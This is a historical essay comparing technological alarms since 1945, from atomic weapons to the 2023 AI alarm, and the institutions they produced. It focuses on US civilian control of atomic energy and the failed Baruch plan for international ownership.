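# Historical moments of technological alarm and the institutions they left behind

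## What is being compared, and what counts as a lasting institution

A technological alarm is a short period in which fear of a technology rises sharply among experts, the public and officials at once. The atomic bomb set off the first of several alarms since 1945. Later ones concerned gene splicing, nuclear power, the nuclear arms race, global warming and, in 2023, artificial intelligence. Each time, experts warned of great harm, newspapers and politicians took up the warning, and somebody proposed a remedy, such as a law, an agency, a treaty, a pause in research or a set of safety rules.

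American nuclear power companies still pay for the inspection body they founded within a year of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody. The campaign to freeze the nuclear arsenals brought several hundred thousand people onto the streets of New York in 1982 but left no public body. The size of the danger evidently does not explain the difference, since a nuclear war would be far worse than a damaged reactor. Why did some alarms leave working institutions behind and others not?

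| Alarm | Trigger | Who raised it | What they asked for | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1945–46 | The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb | Civilian control at home and international control abroad | Civilian agencies that inherited the work of the US Atomic Energy Commission; no international owner of atomic energy |
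| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | New techniques for joining genes from different organisms | Molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford | A pause on some experiments, then safety rules | Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, and local safety committees |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Partial meltdown of a reactor in Pennsylvania | Local residents, the press and a presidential commission | Better-trained operators and stricter oversight | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body |
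| Nuclear freeze and nuclear winter, 1980–84 | The arms build-up, and calculations that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet | Peace campaigners and atmospheric scientists | A halt to new nuclear weapons on both sides, and deep cuts | A successor campaign group; no permanent scientific panel |
| Climate, 1988 | A hot, dry American summer and James Hansen's testimony to the Senate | Climate scientists, then United Nations bodies | Regular reviews of the science and cuts in emissions | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and a UN climate treaty |
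| AI, 2023 | The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | AI researchers and company heads, in open letters | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems; priority for the risk of extinction | Government testing bodies in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and some new laws |

The institutions only loosely matched what those who raised the alarm had asked for. The biologists probably came closest, since the federal guidelines of June 1976 drew heavily on their recommendations, according to the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser in *We've Been Here Before*. The atomic scientists won civilian control at home but lost the international half of their programme, and the people who wanted a pause in 2023 got testing offices. Aidinoff and Kaiser, who study the atomic and biological cases alongside forensic science, find that scientists often took a special part in setting norms but never decided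 alone how society would govern a technology. The wishes of those who raised the alarm therefore cannot fully explain the last column of the table.

### Four checks

A durable institution is a body, rule or treaty that still does its original job after the alarm has faded and at least one government has changed. Four checks make this definition usable:

1. It has its own legal or contractual basis.
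2. It has a secure budget and staff.
3. It has a lever, which means something that makes disobedience costly, such as lost grants, dearer insurance, fines or a withdrawn licence.
4. Its function has survived a change of government.

A statute, a treaty or a binding contract between companies meets the requirement for a legal basis. A minister's announcement or a president's order is weaker, because a successor can cancel it without a legislature's approval. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, created a commission that only Congress could abolish.

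No public budget is entirely safe, so an institution's money and staff can only be more or less secure. It is useful to distinguish a body that is funded by a regular appropriation or members' dues and employs its own people from one that depends on a single grant and staff lent by other offices.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, because he feared that somebody would use them to build a bomb. He could not compel them, and some refused. He then proposed that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, while editors held back the dangerous ones. As Aidinoff and Kaiser recount, this plan also depended on voluntary compliance. It even backfired, because the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission had become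 scarce in the main American physics journal and pressed their own government harder.

A change of government matters because new leaders need not keep their predecessors' promises. For a private body, or one that many governments own jointly, the relevant change is a change in the government whose support it most needs.

Whether the function survived is the outcome to be explained, and a legal basis, steady money and a lever are possible reasons for it. It is better to score these four checks separately, because combining them into a single verdict would make "institutions with levers last" true by definition. A body that passes all four is fully durable, while one that keeps doing its job for decades without a lever is a partial case and evidence that levers are not always necessary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research and gives no orders, looks like such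 a partial case.

### The name and the function

Survival is also hard to observe, because an organisation's name and its work can change independently. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) describes three possible outcomes for a government organisation after the first surge of public interest. Under "maintenance", it continues with the same task. Under "termination", the government abolishes it without replacing it. Under "succession", one or more new organisations replace it and deal with similar problems or serve similar people.

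Governments often move offices between departments without changing their work. The work can also change while the structure stays largely the same. Peters and Hogwood give the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment. A list of surviving names would therefore be misleading. It would leave out the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in the 1970s, even though civilians still control atomic energy in the United States. It would also include any office that kept its name but quietly dropped the job it was founded to do, a case that is more deceptive and probably easier to miss.

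The American response to the AI alarm already calls for this distinction. The government's testing body opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The testing body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page revised at the end of that month, has the new term in its title and still lists testing and evaluation among the agency's activities. New vocabulary on a web page is poor evidence of whether the institution has lasted. That depends on whether its staff still test advanced models and whether a bad result has consequences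 for anyone.

### Downs: attention fades, institutions stay

Three accounts of public attention are relevant here, all from American political research. In the oldest, *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in most domestic problems follows a regular "issue-attention cycle", driven more by boredom and media habits than by changes in the problem itself.

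The cycle has five stages. At first, a bad condition exists but only some experts or interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic event, or some other cause, brings "alarmed discovery" and optimism that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that make smog. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, others avoid a threatening subject and others get bored. By this time, a newer issue is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

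This is a surprisingly hopeful theory for institutions. Downs held that the agencies and programmes founded during the peak "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. If he is right, we would expect most alarms to leave behind an agency or programme that survives, though smaller than its founders hoped and short of money.

Downs's own example shows how much depends on the meaning of "persist", because he was wrong about the agency but right about at least one of its functions. The agency was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was at the centre of President Johnson's War on Poverty and still running when Downs wrote. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981. Head Start, the preschool programme that the office had launched, continued in a different department.

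Peters and Hogwood also point out that Downs never makes clear whether people discover the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If they discover it before, the proposal may fail, but if they discover it after, an agency already exists, with resources to defend itself, clients who may have a right to be consulted, and employees who could lose their jobs. This provides a mechanism for persistence, which Downs mostly asserts. It also suggests that speed matters a great deal, because an institution founded while the public is enthusiastic can survive the public's later disappointment.

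It is less clear how well the cycle fits technological alarms. Downs thought it applied to problems that already hurt a minority, such as poverty or bad public transport. In most of the six cases, the harm lay in the future and threatened everybody. Fear of such harm might fade faster because there are no victims to photograph, or it might return with each new demonstration of the danger.

### Kingdon: the proposal must be ready

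The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments act on some problems and ignore others that are equally important. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, was based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his theory and its later history.

Kingdon described policymaking as three separate "streams" rather than an orderly sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts devise solutions and a politician picks the best. In the problem stream, attention shifts from issue to issue. In the policy stream, researchers, officials and lobbyists slowly develop proposals, often for some other purpose or before anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and the willingness of those in power to act. When all three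 come together, a policy window opens. Major change is then possible for a limited time, but most windows close before anyone has used them.

Attention can shift in a week, but a serious proposal may need years of what Kingdon called "softening". Its supporters must show that it would work at a tolerable cost, and specialists, the public and elected politicians must all find it acceptable. People who want change therefore prepare a solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon called those who make the connection policy entrepreneurs.

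An alarm should therefore produce an institution only where somebody had a workable proposal ready or could adapt one very fast. A second implication, which seems underrated, is that the new institution will resemble whatever proposal was available, so frightened governments may get a body designed for a different problem.

Kingdon's theory stops at the moment of decision, however, and does little to explain whether a new agency will still exist thirty years later. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review of this research, treats stability as a problem that the framework leaves to other theories. More basically, Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether the streams are precise enough to test or only a flexible metaphor. After the fact, one can nearly always say that a window was open when a law passed and closed when one failed. To avoid that, one has to establish from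 the record whether a written proposal existed before the alarm began.

### Birkland: events open the door

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it to sudden events that happen at a particular place and time. His 1997 book *After Disaster* draws its evidence from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to policymakers at the same moment. Officials and industries therefore lose their usual chance to learn of a problem first and contain it quietly.

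In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field, and that organised groups then try to widen or confine the debate. In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) connected this with Downs. Advocates of change hurry to attach their proposal to the event while the alarm lasts, and their opponents try to delay until the discussion moves on to costs. He also stressed that an event does not guarantee a change of policy. At most, it breaks a deadlock or speeds up something already under way.

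Three Mile Island is the only one of the six alarms that clearly fits the narrow definition. Hiroshima was sudden and terrible, but it was a deliberate act of war. The biologists of 1974 were worried about accidents that had not happened, nuclear winter was a prediction from a computer model, and the AI alarm of 2023 followed the release of commercial products. If governments act because of visible disasters, Three Mile Island should have left the strongest institution, and the alarms without a disaster should have left weak ones or none. The survival of the recombinant DNA rules does not fit this prediction well.

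The three accounts differ most clearly over the alarms that left little behind. Downs's theory has trouble explaining the early 1980s, because such a high peak of public attention should have produced an agency or programme. A follower of Kingdon would look for what was missing, perhaps a proposal that a government could adopt or a president who wanted it. Birkland's work would explain the outcome by the lack of any single event that the campaigners could use.

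### What six cases can support

Six cases cannot settle a dispute among three theories, particularly when each differs in technology, decade and politics. A larger sample would be hard to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for occasions when private actors restrained a dangerous technology with little help from government. It found only six that somewhat resembled AI development, including Szilard's effort of 1939 and the biologists' conference of 1975.

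The way these cases come to be remembered is a worse problem than the small number of them. Historians and journalists remember alarms that were loud or that produced something, so an alarm that did neither is unlikely to appear on anybody's list. The share of successes in the table therefore can't be used to reliably estimate the odds that a new alarm will succeed. Comparison can still show the steps by which a particular proposal became an agency or failed, and it can refute claims that something never works or is always necessary. Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that people who discuss new technologies rely too heavily on a single analogy, usually the Manhattan Project or the 1975 conference. They think that no past episode matches AI perfectly and that the differences are themselves instructive.

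The cases are also not independent. The biologists of the 1970s knew what had happened to the atomic scientists, and people who worry about AI have studied both. A route that worked once may therefore recur because somebody copied it, which makes it look more natural than it is.

Most of the evidence is American, and so are the theories. Downs wrote about the American public, and Kingdon about a federal system in which president, Congress and bureaucracy can each block the others. Cairney and Zahariadis report that researchers have since applied Kingdon's ideas to at least 65 countries, but note that the ideas seem a less obvious fit for Britain, where one party can dominate Parliament. A British government with a secure majority can quickly create an office or close one that its predecessor created. That matters for the AI testing bodies, which are also by far the youngest institutions in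 the table. Those in Britain and the United States have each outlasted one change of government, while the recombinant DNA rules have existed for half a century.

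## Scientists lobby for a law: civilian control of atomic energy in the United States

The atomic scientists began their campaign before the public knew about the bomb. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's branch at the University of Chicago, wrote to the Secretary of War to argue against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text.

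Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries. Their reasons mostly concerned what would happen after the war. They argued that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for long, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science, and that it could not corner the world's uranium. A bigger arsenal would be little protection against an enemy who struck first. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and they were close, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They thought that only an international agreement with real inspection could prevent an arms race, and that a country that had just used the weapon without warning would have trouble persuading others to trust it.

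The Interim Committee, the officials advising President Truman on the bomb, reaffirmed on 21 June that the United States should use it, so the report failed in its immediate purpose. But by the time news of Hiroshima broke in August, some of the scientists had worked out a political position on a subject that almost nobody else had been allowed to think about.

### The War Department's bill

The War Department had also prepared a bill, which two lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted for the Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in Congress on 3 October 1945 with Truman's support. It would have given a commission of civilian and military members control over all atomic materials, plants, patents and technical information. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, anyone who broke its secrecy rules would have faced up to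 ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

The bill appalled many of the scientists. It gave great power to a full-time administrator and a deputy, and military officers could fill both posts in some circumstances. Physicists feared that the secrecy rules would stop them from discussing their own work and would keep young people out of the field. Petitioners from Chicago and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project had enriched uranium, raised what seems the best objection, that the commission would be almost immune from outside criticism because its own security regulations could hide its decisions.

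May then made things worse for himself by scheduling only one day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department. Szilard and others called this a "shocking abuse" and went to Washington to demand more hearings, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The scientists disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the project's most famous physicists, found it acceptable, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, although Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory Oppenheimer had directed, were still arguing about it in mid-October. Opposition was strongest among the staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge.

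The scientists could organise quickly because the army had gathered them in a few large laboratories. Each site formed its own association, and the associations kept in touch by telegram and telephone. By the end of October, the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, joined the campaign. May conceded a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. John Snyder, who ran the government office in charge of converting the economy to peacetime, had also complained to Truman that the bill neglected research into peaceful uses of atomic energy.

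### The McMahon bill and its amendments

The scientists now needed a bill of their own. Brien McMahon, an ambitious first-term senator from Connecticut, had become chairman of a special Senate committee on atomic energy, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. The committee's members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On 20 December, McMahon introduced a bill that proposed a commission of full-time civilians and favoured spreading scientific information. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, opposed it, and the Atomic Archive lists weak security and the small role for the military among his reasons.

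In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened supporters of military control. The Senate committee added a Military Liaison Committee to the bill, with the right to know about all of the commission's work that had military applications. If the liaison committee objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the matter to the president.

The secrecy provisions changed even more. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August, all data about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) or using it for power counted as "restricted data" unless the commission decided otherwise. Disclosing restricted data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States carried up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same penalty the scientists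 had objected to in October. Disclosing it with intent to harm the country could carry the death penalty.

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, told The Harvard Crimson that the revised bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*). His assessment seems about right.

Kingdon's theory fits this case fairly well, with one complication. The War Department's proposal was the best prepared in October 1945, but it lost, so having a draft ready was not enough. Yet McMahon's bill kept that proposal's central idea, a single commission that would own nearly everything. The scientists changed who would run the institution much more than its design.

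### How the commission worked

The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. They could hold no other job, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The commission owned all fissile material in the country, including any that others produced later, and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. It could lend material to researchers and hospitals, but it had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards. Even moving uranium ore from the mine required a licence. Few regulators have had a stronger means of enforcing their rules. The commission also had a statute and money from Congress, so it easily met the first three checks for a durable institution.

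The Atomic Energy Commission's main business was weapons. When it took over, the stockpile contained parts for perhaps seven bombs, none fully assembled. By 1967 the United States had more than 31,000 warheads. The 1946 Act permitted no commercial nuclear industry, so at first the commission had little to regulate apart from its own work and its contractors'.

That changed with a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954. Congress feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to develop civilian nuclear power, and it told the commission to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from them. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the commission now had three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. They consider it unworkable for a single agency to do all three.

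### Promoter and regulator under one roof

This problem appeared within two years. In January 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

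The commissioners expected further tests to answer the safety questions before the reactor started, and they knew that a serious accident could ruin the industry. But Congress was pressing them to get reactors built, and they could always leave safety doubts to later research. Walker and Wellock write that officials found it easier to assume someone would solve the safety problems than to assume someone would build the reactors.

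Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked its staff whether to split the commission in two. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress settled for smaller reforms in 1957, including public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the outside experts' reports.

Orders for reactors then boomed. Between 1965 and 1970, the commission's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew roughly sevenfold. The new reactors were much larger, and engineers could no longer count on the containment building to hold if the core melted. Safety came to depend on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if the normal coolant escapes.

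In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. They let the coolant escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the water's path, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. The commission's response did more damage than the test, because it tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee, and then hurriedly issued interim rules. When the news came out, it gave strong evidence to critics who had accused the commission of putting promotion ahead of safety. The commission had also been moving money from safety research on existing reactors to the development of fast breeders.

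The Atomic Energy Commission's reputation never recovered. In July 1971, a federal court ruled that the commission had made "a mockery" of the new law on environmental reviews. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told the industry to stop expecting the commission to defend its interests. But public hearings on emergency cooling continued through 1972 and 1973 and revealed disagreements among the commission's own experts.

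The oil embargo of 1973–74 gave the final push to splitting the commission. President Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, partly in the hope that it would approve reactors faster. Critics of nuclear power wanted the split for nearly the opposite reason. Congress had first considered the proposal in 1956, and its passage in response to a different problem is the clearest example of a policy window in the commission's history.

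President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and the promotion of atomic energy. The Administration became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the Commission and the Department both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. Both still operate in 2026, although the accident at Three Mile Island forced the Commission to rewrite many of its rules. Peters and Hogwood call this kind of change succession. The original agency's functions have continued for about eighty years, the first 28 of them under the agency itself.

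### What the scientists built for themselves

The local associations formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists in November 1945, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It started with a small Washington office and one secretary, and had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the federation's *Our History*. By 1969 it was running on about $7,000 a year and mostly volunteer labour. It recovered by changing from a movement of scientists into a professional policy organisation, starting in the 1980s.

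As of 2026, the Federation of American Scientists works on climate, energy, government capacity and new technologies, and still runs a project that publishes information about nuclear arsenals. In one of its proposals, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu calls for independent research centres to check the government's classified assessments of AI models. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

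The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began in Chicago in December 1945 as a six-page newsletter, with Rabinowitch among its founders. In 1947 it introduced the Doomsday Clock, a clock face on its cover whose hands are set closer to midnight when the editors think catastrophe is nearer. The *Bulletin* is now a website and a magazine published every two months. The *Journal overview* lists nuclear weapons, climate change and "disruptive technologies" among its subjects.

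Neither organisation has ever had the power to make policy, so they can only publish and persuade. Both have nevertheless outlived the commission that the scientists fought for, probably because they were cheap to run and free to take up other issues. The *Bulletin* still does recognisably the same job. The Federation began as a campaign for international control of atomic energy. It has kept its name and some of its nuclear work, but that campaign is no longer its main activity.

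### Did the scientists win?

The usual verdict is that the scientists succeeded. Garisto credits them with shaping the next half-century of science in government, and the National WWII Museum concludes that they succeeded in their broader mission. Their slogan, "No secret; no defense; world control", is a harder standard to meet.

The scientists did win civilian control, but it achieved less than the term suggests. Civilians ran the programme, but they built the arsenal that the scientists had warned about. Under Truman, the commission kept nearly all the finished bombs. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held almost all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though they still needed the president's authority to use them. It is also unclear how different a commission under the War Department's bill would have been, since civilians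 could have run that one as well.

The scientists mostly lost on secrecy. The Act made every new fact about atomic weapons secret from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the museum's account that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed. It also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone who needed access. In August 1949, the Senate voted to extend FBI checks to all holders of the commission's research fellowships. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported that the measure passed on a voice vote. The Federation had urged scientists to write to their senators against it, but their letters had much less effect than the campaign of 1945.

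The loyalty rules were applied even to Oppenheimer, who as chairman of the commission's main advisory committee had advised in 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953, the commission suspended his security clearance, citing that advice as well as his links with communists before and during the war. After a hearing of about four weeks in the spring of 1954, a review board found him loyal but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one, a day before his contract as a consultant would have expired. Strauss, the chairman, and the other commissioners were civilians whom the law protected against arbitrary dismissal, but it did not protect their advisers in the same way. The case shows that civilian control was a poor safeguard for a scientist who gave unwelcome advice. It does not show that the scientists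 backed the wrong bill in 1945, because a more military commission would probably not have been gentler. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

Congress alone could not establish world control, the last part of the slogan, but the Act left room for it. Any later treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting parts of the law, and the ban on sharing industrial information with other countries would last only until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. By the time Truman signed the Act, the Baruch Plan, the American plan for international ownership, was already in trouble at the United Nations.

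## The failed plan for international ownership of atomic energy

The plan grew out of a search for a workable system of inspection. In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy, and in December Stalin agreed that the United Nations should set up a commission to study it. In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to develop an American position. The committee passed most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Three others were executives at New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. The fifth was Robert Oppenheimer, who, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), taught the others about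 atomic energy and drafted most of their report.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, describes how its five signatories first looked for a way to make inspection provide security. After about seven weeks, they had agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not do so.

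### Why inspection alone would fail

Making a nuclear bomb and generating nuclear power involve much of the same work. A uranium reactor produces plutonium whether or not its owner wants a weapon, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel (by raising the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most readily) can also enrich it for a bomb. If every country could run such plants after promising not to build weapons, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended to do with the product, which could change overnight.

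The consultants also thought that inspection would be miserable for everyone involved. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of preventing the diversion of material. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. They expected Americans to resent this as much as anybody. Capable scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for bad faith, and an agency that did no research would soon fall behind and be unable to find factories that used processes unknown to its staff.

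The deepest problem was that rival countries, all building dangerous plants, would suspect one another, and this suspicion would give them a reason to cheat. The consultants still wanted inspection, but under new rules that would leave much less to inspect.

### An authority that would own the mines

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material, and do all the mining and refining. It would run all the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and only it could research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and science, operate small research reactors and eventually run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

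International ownership would make cheating much easier to detect. A uranium mine would not prove a violation if countries were allowed to mine for peaceful purposes. But if only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation from the day it opened, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called such a sign a "red light". The Authority's geologists would know where to look for ore, and its engineers could advise power stations and watch for anything suspicious during the same visit.

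A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants admitted that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those within its borders, its rivals would have similar plants within theirs. The plan therefore offered time to react but could not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb.

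Two of the technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that the fuel would run a power station but not explode. They acknowledged that a country could reverse this with a large effort. General Groves and several scientists criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience has not supported it. Uranium also proved more abundant than people had believed, which made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s, according to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026). An Authority founded in 1947 would probably have needed a new design within ten years.

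The consultants were much less definite about timing. They said control of raw materials had to come first, but left negotiators to decide when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop production at the outset. The consultants assured readers that if the effort collapsed halfway, "the United States will at all times be in a favorable position". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could also read that assurance.

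### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added his own terms. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a very different proposal five days later.

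| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, with more room for private mining and refining | National governments |
| Punishment | Left open | Penalties that the treaty fixes in advance | Each country's own laws |
| Veto | Left open | No veto to protect violators | Veto stays |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | A matter for negotiation | Once the control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

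Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. But the UN Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) veto penalties, and Baruch insisted on removing that right in atomic matters.

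Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was also pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and the Security Council's voting rules would hardly matter by then.

Baruch also settled the question of timing, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only after an adequate control system, including punishments, was in operation. Gromyko wanted every country to renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks first, while two committees under the Security Council worked on exchanging information and enforcing the ban. Since only the United States had any stocks, it would have had to destroy them in return for a promise it could not yet check.

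### Who goes first

In July, Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, explained to the president why Baruch's plan was difficult for the Soviet Union. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, which were American ignorance of how far its atomic research had got and of how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Wallace said Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards immediately, after which the Americans would decide whether to go on playing.

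A simple calculation shows how much trust this required. The numbers are invented for illustration and stand for how good each outcome looks to a Soviet leader:

- Both countries complete the plan and neither has the bomb: 100.
- The Soviet Union refuses and builds its own bomb: 60.
- The Soviet Union opens its mines and laboratories, and the United States then keeps its bombs: 0.

Let *p* be the probability, in the Soviet leader's view, that the United States will complete the plan. Accepting is worth 100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or simply 100*p*, and refusing is worth 60. Accepting is therefore better only if *p* is above 60 per cent. More generally, if *C* is the value of completed control, *B* the value of building a bomb and *L* the value of being left exposed, a leader who prefers control to a bomb should accept when

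*p* > (*B* − *L*) / (*C* − *L*)

| Illustrative case | *C* | *B* | *L* | American completion must seem likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Exposure could invite an attack | 100 | 60 | −100 | 80% |
| A bomb of one's own is worth more | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Each side gives up a little at a time | 100 | 60 | 50 | 20% |
| A bomb is better than completed control | 100 | 110 | 0 | No probability is high enough |

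The fear of attack had some basis. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union could get the bomb, and an international survey of Soviet mines and plants would have helped them choose targets. Completing the plan would also have taken several American decisions over many years. If there were four stages and the United States was 90 per cent likely to go ahead at each one, the chance of completing all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That probability is high enough with the starting values, but not if revealing the mines and plants could invite an attack.

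Gromyko's proposal reversed the order and so moved the risk to the Americans, who would have had to disarm and then wait to see whether the Soviet Union opened up. Alternating small steps can reduce this risk, because a side that quits early leaves the other only slightly worse off, but atomic secrets are hard to divide this way. A country can't hide a mine again after inspectors have mapped it, and American scientists would still have known how to make bombs after the United States scrapped its own.

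### From deadlock to the Soviet test

According to the Atomic Archive, neither side changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. In July, American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on warships. In October, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the plan and Baruch himself before the UN General Assembly. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so everyone understood the Soviet abstention as a rejection of the plan.

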